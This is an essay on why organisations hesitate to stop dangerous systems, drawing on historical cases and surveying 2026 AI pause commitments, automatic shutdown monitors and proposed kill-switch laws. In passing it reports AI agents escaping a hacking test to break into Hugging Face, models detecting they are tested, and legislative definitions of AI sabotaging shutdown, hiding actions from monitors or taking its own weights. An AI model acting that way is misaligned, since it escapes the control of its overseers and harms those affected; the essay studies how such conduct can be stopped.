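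The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House and the Chinese government published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), although the American version used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".

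One government could use such a channel to warn the other that an AI agent's escape was an accident and not an attack. It could also pass on evidence that a type of system was dangerous, which would bring the two governments' estimates of p closer together. But neither government promised to stop anything.

Trump ruled out a slowdown the same week. Arab News quotes him as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would stay ahead.

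A large lead makes it easier for a country to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week halt in the United States would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. Trump's remark makes more sense if he values the lead for its own sake, or doesn't think any danger justifies giving up part of it.

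Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but also for more open-source AI. More open-source models could make it harder to stop later, because nobody can recall published weights.

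Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They did not resolve their dispute over AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The dispute matters for any future agreement to stop because Barnett's plan depends on both countries knowing where the chips are.

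### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Rival states have stopped a dangerous activity together without a treaty. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the only countries with nuclear weapons, and fallout from their tests alarmed people around the world. All three carried out many tests that year but had stopped by early November, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

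The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, although no inspectors enforced it. Each side could detect a large explosion in the other's territory, so neither could hide a large test. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

The commitment to pause nuclear testing weakened well before it ended. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. American scientists at Los Alamos also secretly ran very small nuclear experiments that their government did not count as tests.

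On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests. It exploded a bomb two days later and dozens more by early November, including the most powerful ever tested. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September. President Kennedy later said that the Soviet Union had spent months preparing in secret, and that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

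The other side could see explosions but not the preparations for them, so the country that planned to break the moratorium gained a head start. A developer could likewise use an AI pause to prepare data, chips and training methods for the day it ended. The small American experiments point to another weakness, that each party decided for itself what counted as a test. Anthropic similarly decides for itself which work is safety research and therefore exempt from its 14-day wait.

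In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where violations were easy to detect, but allowed them underground, where detection was harder.

### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

In wartime, having a rival can make it harder to decide to switch off a dangerous system, even if doing so would remove nearly all of the danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States used Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at another Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft.

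American commanders kept the batteries in service. Published accounts suggest that some crews left their launchers on standby so they could not fire until an officer ordered them made ready. On 2 April one battery's radar showed a missile that did not exist. The officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was set to fire automatically, and it launched before anyone had confirmed the target. It shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

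The share of the risk that a shutdown would remove, s, was close to 1 here, because only Patriot batteries could make this mistake. The enemy affected C instead, because Iraq was firing real missiles that Patriot crews were shooting down, and a general who switched off the batteries would have left soldiers exposed. A restriction looked like a sensible compromise. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded that the system relied too heavily on automatic operation and needed closer human control.

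A government that used AI to defend its computer networks could face the same choice. If it found the system dangerous in the middle of an attack, it would probably restrict the system and hope the restriction worked.

### Why geneticists kept their promise

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. They had no proof that this could happen, but scientists appear to have kept to the halt until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

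The geneticists involved in the 1974 halt were also competing, for discoveries and prizes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Several features of the halt support this argument.

The scientists gave up only some experiments, and they knew that a meeting about restarting them would take place within months. Relatively few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most relied on public money, which funding agencies could withhold. A scientist also had little to gain by cheating, because credit comes from publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. By contrast, an AI company can secretly train a model and earn money from it later without revealing when it was trained.

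Nobody was yet selling products made with the technique, either. Genentech, one of the first companies to do so, was founded in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that agreement had been easier because most of the researchers worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He thought it would be much harder in fields where many scientists work for companies.

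## Who decides, and why organisations keep going

Even if every rival agreed to stop, somebody inside each organisation would still have to give the order, and that person's interests may differ from the organisation's. A shift manager who leaves a dangerous system running will not bear most of the damage, so k is close to zero unless the disaster threatens the manager's own life. But a manager who stops production for no good reason may lose a promotion or a job. Ordering a stop can therefore be against the interests of each person who could do it, even when the organisation would gain.

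Many people never make this calculation. They may doubt that they are allowed to stop the system, assume that a colleague will do it, or find it hard to give up on a project they chose themselves.

### Authority that people are afraid to use

Gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an Occidental oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. Pipelines connected it to other platforms, including Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* recounts that Claymore and Tartan kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, although their crews could see it. The crews did not feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore.

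The managers of the platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha could have shut down their own production. Each platform controlled its own production, according to BTW Media, and Piper Alpha's manager had no direct control over the others. Restarting could have taken days, and a manager who waited for orders could expect less blame than one who stopped production without them.

It is hard to know how many of the 167 deaths an earlier stop would have prevented. A timeline in IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin* shows that the gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20, 20 minutes after the first big explosion. Stopping the pumps in those 20 minutes would not have emptied the pipeline, which was already full of gas. The line from Claymore held until about 23:20, but by then the fire had badly weakened the platform. Continued pumping fed the fire, though the gas already in the pipes might have destroyed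 Piper Alpha anyway.

Fear of blame can raise a person's stopping threshold far above the organisation's. Suppose an employee cares only about avoiding punishment, and that a stop would certainly prevent the disaster. Let f be the chance of punishment for a needless stop, and m the chance of an equally severe punishment for letting a disaster happen. The employee should then stop the system only if the probability of disaster is above:

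**personal threshold = f / (f + m)**

| Chance of punishment for a needless stop | Chance of punishment for letting a disaster happen | Personal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

In the first row, the employee waits until disaster is more likely than not, because having no instructions is usually a good excuse for leaving the system on, while believing it was dangerous may not be a good excuse for shutting it down. The company can greatly lower this threshold by promising not to punish honest mistakes, if its staff believe it. Most people also care about the victims, so real thresholds should be lower than those in the table. But even the lowest threshold in the table is 11 times the 0.1% at which a company should stop if stopping costs $10 billion and prevents a loss of $10 trillion.

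OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts should make its employees more willing to order a stop, because anyone who orders a needless one under the rule can say they were following instructions.

### When several people could act

People may be less likely to stop a system when they know that others could. Giving several people the power to stop it may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, even though only one of them has to act.

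In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which students talked over an intercom and heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. That voice was a recording, as were those of any other listeners. The last column below shows the probability that at least one person would have gone for help if all the listeners had been real and had decided independently.

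| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who went for help during the seizure | Chance that at least one listener would |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

The victim would have been no safer with five listeners than with one, because each extra listener was another possible helper but made the others less likely to help. If AI developers, cloud providers and regulators behave in the same way, four parties able to switch off a system may be little better than one.

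The students could not see how the others were reacting, but people in a meeting can. If everyone else looks calm, they may take this as evidence that nothing is wrong. An organisation can also divide up a problem until nobody understands it well enough to feel alarmed.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. The engineer responsible for the part called it the "switch from hell". GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars in February 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* puts the delay before the recall at 11 years.

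GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and searched more than 41 million documents. He found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. The article adds that GM paid for the report and had linked at least 13 deaths to the switch.

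Engineers initially classified the stalling as an inconvenience to customers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the problem then got less attention, and that cost became an obstacle to fixing it when it should have been "immaterial". The engineers did not realise that a stalled car's airbags would fail to inflate in a crash. They underestimated L, the size of the possible loss, because they were comparing the cost of a repair with the annoyance of a stalled engine.

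Several committees considered the switch between 2004 and 2006, without urgency. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one of them, meant partly to catch this sort of mistake, brought together engineers from different parts of the vehicle who were supposed to notice when a fault in one part affected another. GM's lawyers began to see accidents and claims related to the switch in early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. Lawyers responsible for safety and lawyers who handled the lawsuits sat together on the committees that decided whether to settle such claims, but a committee can settle a claim without considering whether the car should be on the road.

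In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the car's ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. GM had a copy of his report for years before its own investigators made the same connection.

GM employees had names for the ways they avoided responsibility. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed that somebody should act, and then nobody did (GM Authority, 2014). In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that those others were responsible. No single person had to decide to leave a deadly fault in place, so nobody had to feel guilty about it.

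Delay also made the recall more expensive. GM sold more than 200,000 of the compact cars each year from 2005 to 2007, so a recall at the end of that period would have involved at least 600,000 more cars than one at the start.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, thought Valukas had been too lenient with GM's leaders. It pointed out that his report omitted a recall over stalling that senior GM committees had approved in May 2004, and that American regulators had won court cases in the 1970s establishing that a sudden loss of power is a safety defect. If the group is right, GM's senior managers did not need to know about the airbags to see that the cars were dangerous. Reluctance to pay for a recall would then explain more of the delay, and confusion among engineers less.

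OpenAI's evidence was also split between teams before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The confusion lasted weeks, compared with years at GM. An AI developer can search its records much faster than a carmaker can inspect crashed cars, but someone still has to be responsible for combining the evidence from different teams.

### Boards that knew the product was dangerous

Directors may keep a product on sale despite evidence that it is dangerous. In an experiment from the 1970s, groups played the board of a drug company deciding what to do about a dangerous drug called Panalba. Armstrong reports in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* that none of the 57 groups playing the standard version would take the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When he described this decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible.

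Armstrong attributed the difference to the role. Someone reading about the case is free to think about the patients, while someone playing a director may feel obliged to protect the company. The same person could honestly say that any decent board would withdraw the drug and then vote to keep selling it. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say they would switch off a dangerous AI system.

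The result is unlikely to be chance, because if 5% of such boards were willing to withdraw the drug, all 57 groups would refuse only about one time in 20. But this was a role-play in which nobody could die from the drug or go to prison for selling it, and players may have thought they were meant to defend the company. The experiment was based on a real antibiotic, though, and its manufacturer, Upjohn, also fought in court, unsuccessfully, to keep it on the American market.

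The imaginary directors were also safe from the drug, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI company's system might harm the company's own directors, and that risk would raise k. Their role would still encourage them to think about the company first, especially if the danger seemed more remote than next quarter's revenue.

### Putting more into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action that they chose themselves. It could affect AI companies because the executives who approved a system's release may later have to decide whether to withdraw it, and withdrawing it may mean admitting they were wrong.

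In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested the idea on 240 business students. Each played a financial executive at a struggling company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Half of them chose which division would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that an earlier executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw figures for the next five years. Some saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and others saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

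Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because the original choice would no longer look like a mistake if the division recovered.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce this result. The table shows how much people gave to the division they had originally chosen.

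| Experiment | People who made the first choice | Share after bad results | Share after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 119 students | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues (1993) | 365 students | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Dhanda and colleagues (2025) | About 200 of 400 people online | 42% | 57% |

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. The figures in the table are averages over seven comparisons, and in five of them, people gave slightly less to a failing division than to a successful one. The researchers also criticised the original design because the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more in future, so nobody could say that backing the failing one was a mistake.

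In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues followed Staw's procedure closely and published their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. People who had chosen the failing division gave it $8.4 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited somebody else's choice gave it $7.0 million. Making the first choice still mattered, but it mattered after good results too, and bad results made people give less money, the opposite of what Staw had found.

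In a Polish replication with 365 people, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) did not find even the effect of making the first choice. They wrote that participants "simply invested more in more promising projects".

The evidence is better for a related effect, in which people continue a project because they have already spent money on it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. This is worrying because AI developers spend heavily on training before they know how a model will behave. However, combining studies does not remove the bias that arises if researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones.

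Experts who get clear feedback may not make this mistake. Garland and his co-authors (1990) asked petroleum geologists whether they would keep funding an imaginary oil-drilling venture. The more dry wells the venture had already paid for, the less willing the geologists were to drill another, because each dry well was also evidence that there was no oil. An AI developer that has spent heavily on a model might similarly treat each failed safety test as a reason to give up on it. OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra and on two unfinished models, although it had already paid to train them.

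Leaders may also persist because other people reward it. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people put more trust in decision-makers who stick with a course of action despite poor prospects. If staff and investors think the same way, a chief executive who withdraws a model may look unreliable, and persisting can be in the executive's interest even if the executive knows it is bad for the company.

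An obvious remedy is to let somebody else decide whether to continue. This would cut the money given to the failing division by about 17%, based on figures from the 2025 replication. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested the remedy in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found that it helped under some conditions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 test with mixed results. Another suggestion is to make decision-makers answer for how they reached their decision, but a 2021 attempt to replicate that effect failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*.

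So escalation is probably the weakest explanation for why organisations keep going. A new decision-maker would still be useful, because people who did not approve a system's release have less to lose by admitting that it is dangerous.

### Why pilots continue bad landings

Airline pilots know they are allowed to abandon a landing, and they would be among the first to die in a crash. If unclear authority and a low k were the only obstacles to stopping, pilots should be very good at it.

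Airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed, height and rate of descent as it comes in to land. An approach outside these limits is called "unstable". If it is still unstable at a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the rules require a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again, but most of the time they land anyway.

Airlines can measure this because their aircraft record the relevant data on every flight. Software picks out the approaches that broke the limits at the set height and counts how many ended in a go-around. Some airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit. The recorded data can make pilots look more reckless than they are, since an aircraft that was slightly too fast for a few seconds may count as unstable even if the pilots corrected its speed well before landing.

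Pilots have several reasons to land rather than go around. The runway is in sight and landing is at most a minute away. A go-around burns fuel, delays the passengers and has risks of its own, partly because pilots rarely do one outside a simulator. They have also landed safely from similar approaches before, and may conclude that the limits are too strict. NASA's managers became used to damaged seals on the space shuttle in much the same way.

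This experience can mislead even a careful pilot. Suppose one unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an accident, and a pilot makes ten such landings a year for 30 years. The chance of never having an accident is:

**0.9999³⁰⁰ = 97%**

Nearly every pilot would retire believing the rule was too cautious. But a group of airlines whose pilots made 20,000 unstable landings a year would expect two of them to end in accidents. The people who wrote the rule can see the risk across the whole fleet, which a pilot can't judge from their own landings alone.

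An engineer who watches an AI agent behave oddly is in a similar position. The engineer may have seen dozens of odd results that turned out to be harmless, and the task may be almost finished. The company has better evidence about the danger than the engineer does, because it can count such results across all its systems. People may keep going even when they are personally at risk if their own experience suggests that nothing will happen.

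### Toyota's assembly lines

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines often stop production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. They usually fix the problem before the car leaves that section of the line, but if they can't, the line stops.

The arrangement removes several obstacles that the crews near Piper Alpha faced. Workers don't need permission to pull the cord, and their managers expect them to do it. The line then stops unless somebody decides that it is safe to continue, whereas the oil from Claymore and Tartan kept flowing unless somebody decided to stop it.

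Frequent stops make sense because each one costs little. Suppose a short stop costs $5,000, and an uncaught fault will affect 100 cars at $500 each, or $50,000 in total. Stopping the line is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%. If only one pull of the cord in ten stops the line, the average pull costs $500 and the threshold for pulling falls to 1%, so workers should pull the cord even when they think there is probably no fault.

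The same people can behave very differently under different rules. GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of bad labour relations and poor quality. Toyota and GM reopened it together in 1984, using Toyota's methods and mostly the same workers. The factory was soon making some of GM's most reliable cars, so the workers clearly had not been the main problem. They could now pull a cord to stop the line, but the new managers had also changed the training, the division of work and much else, so the cord explains only part of the improvement.

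AI developers can copy this most easily for the least disruptive kinds of stop. OpenAI's monitor pauses a single session for the user to review, which is rather like pulling the cord. A monitor that halted the session unless somebody approved it within a few minutes would resemble the cord more closely.

A habit of making small stops may not prepare an organisation for a large one. In March 2014, Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about faults that could make its cars accelerate unexpectedly, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation. Its assembly workers could stop the line over a loose bolt, but executives decided whether to recall millions of cars, and they had far more to lose by stopping.

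## Whether rules set in advance make a stop more likely

Toyota's workers could stop the production line because their managers had decided in advance who was allowed to do it and what would happen next. Some people think that whether anyone switches off a dangerous AI system likewise depends more on what the people in charge arranged beforehand than on how brave or greedy they are.

Such arrangements can change most parts of the stopping rule. A backup system lowers C, what is lost by stopping. An order that binds every developer raises s, the share of the risk that a stop removes. A fine for carrying on gives the decider more to lose by continuing, and a trigger written before anyone is under pressure can settle who has to prove what.

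### The case for planning ahead

O'Brien and colleagues made this argument in 2023, borrowing a four-stage process from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. In the first stage, the developer lists likely threats, decides which evidence should trigger which response, names the people with authority to act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. In the next three, the developer monitors the model, carries out the response, and then repairs the model and learns from the incident.

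In one imaginary case, a company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour, which makes AI agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, while other agents are working together to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company has already planned for this kind of misuse. Its security manager calls an emergency meeting, and the company brings back the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

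Nobody at this company has to ask whether they are allowed to act. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leaders handling the July alarm did not know how significant the May warnings were, and a working procedure for passing them on might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But the 2023 framework was for models that customers already use, and most of the stops in 2026 involved models still in training or not yet released.

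O'Brien and colleagues did not expect planning alone to be enough. They warned that withdrawing a model could hurt a developer financially and legally, and could let more careless competitors overtake it.

The campaign group ControlAI wants plans that cover several companies at once. It argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer that noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that society might eventually want rules on kill switches, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

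Planning ahead helps partly because the planners have little to lose yet. A company that decides today what would make it withdraw next year's model has no customers for that model. By the time those conditions are met, the company may have millions, and it will be tempted to change the plan.

### Promises to pause

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if a stated event or test result occurs. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of safety levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training if it became able to build more dangerous models before it could put the required protections in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

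The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that the policy required. But Anthropic could also change the policy, and about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

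Anthropic replaced the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead and thinks the danger of catastrophe is serious. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

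These arguments are reasonable, and the first is the familiar one that s is small when rivals carry on. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful only if it still holds when the company has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic has still paused without the pledge. Nine months after dropping it, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Other companies' promises have similar gaps. In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own levels, nobody could punish them for breaking the promise, and several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their plans.

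In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

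The same framework called for OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached its highest level of danger until the company had specified adequate safeguards. This rule may have contributed to the pause in August 2026, when OpenAI was worried about Astra's hacking ability.

A promise changes a company's decision only if breaking it is costly. Take again the developer whose stopping threshold is 10% because s and k are both 0.1. If breaking a promise to stop would also cost it $2 billion in lost trust, the threshold falls to 8%:

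**($10 billion − $2 billion) / (0.1 × 0.1 × $10 trillion) = 8%**

But if the company can rewrite the promise in advance and lose only $0.5 billion in trust, it will do that instead, and the threshold falls only to 9.5%.

A promise to stop if competitors also stop could achieve more. In the two-developer game, both kept their systems running although they would have preferred that both stopped. If each could commit to stopping when the other did, and could check that the other had stopped, both would stop. Amodei has made a similar offer to accept a longer wait before using new models in research if Congress imposes it on everyone.

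### Stops that nobody has to order

A company that doesn't trust itself to stop in time could let a computer do it. American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls too far below its previous close:

| Fall since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
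| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. Regulators first introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the current levels date from 2013. The market reached the 7% level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On the first three of those days it kept falling after trading resumed, and on 16 March it closed 12% down. The halts did not prevent the losses, but they gave investors time to think without anyone having to take responsibility for ordering them.

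China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that halted trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days it was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators suspended the scheme that night. Some critics thought investors had rushed to sell because they feared a halt would trap them.

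A rule that halts stock trading when an index falls 7% is much easier to define than one that switches off a dangerous AI system. Everyone sees the same index at the same moment, but AI researchers have no agreed measure of danger. A developer could use the score on a safety test, but the developer would be the one choosing the test, and the model might detect that it was being tested. Stock exchanges can also tolerate false alarms, because a halt lasts 15 minutes and investors can usually make the same trades afterwards.

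Automatic stops are suitable when software can detect the triggering event, such as an agent connecting to a forbidden network address, and when the stop causes little disruption. Suppose a developer's customers start a million agent sessions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Pausing each flagged session for a few minutes would cause 1,000 needless interruptions a day, which most customers could tolerate. Withdrawing the whole model after every flag would make it unusable.

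The developer could set a second trigger for a bigger stop, automatically suspending the model. False alarms would average about 42 an hour in this example. If they were independent, they would almost never reach 100 in an hour by chance, so the developer could safely set the trigger at 100. However, a faulty software update might set off hundreds of false alarms at once.

Automatic stops can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. An untested automatic stop may make people slower to act, because they assume it will work.

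### The AI Kill Switch Act

Shutdown orders take the decision away from the developer. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to stop those systems.

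The bill would apply to a system only if the company offers it to others, the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a new model in its first year on sale, which may be when people know least about its dangers. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the Commerce Department ordered its suspension. The homeland security secretary could fix this through the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

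An emergency order would require the secretary to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Lieu's text lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from the software that monitors it or can shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
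- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary could act even if no one had died, because a model hiding an action would be enough. But a test result suggesting that a model might do this once customers had it would not count, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

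This exclusion could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, while one of the models involved was unreleased. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

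Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so he was working on the bill before he could have read about the incident. This may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $190 million a day, so if the order covered everything it sold, paying the fine would be much cheaper than obeying. Open defiance still seems unlikely, because the government could ask a court to enforce the order. Anthropic also obeyed the June order within hours, even though it thought the order was mistaken.

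The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time, so a false alarm could cost the same developer about $1.3 billion in sales over a week. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber.

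### Other powers to order a stop

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow a stop before any incident. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from imposing some new duties on developers. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but had not published the text a week later.

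California may act sooner. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to switch off models they controlled. He cited the risk to innovation and worried that the smaller models the bill exempted could also be dangerous. In September 2026 he asked a panel of experts to consider a kill switch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026).

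California published its recommendations on 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a model stopped on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

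Officials could intervene only if the developer failed or refused to act, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would have to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The deadline for reporting a serious incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

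The phrase "compelling evidence" could make the power hard to use. A $10 billion stop that prevents a $10 trillion loss is worth its cost once the chance of that loss exceeds 0.1%. If officials had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they would need a chance above 50%, more than 500 times as high. A court might instead ask for compelling evidence that a small but serious risk exists, which would be much easier to provide. Legislators could settle this by specifying how likely the harm has to be.

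Officials would also need independent evidence. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that reviewed OpenAI's security, says auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

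None of this is law yet. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state wants the power to limit how far companies use AI to design its own successors.

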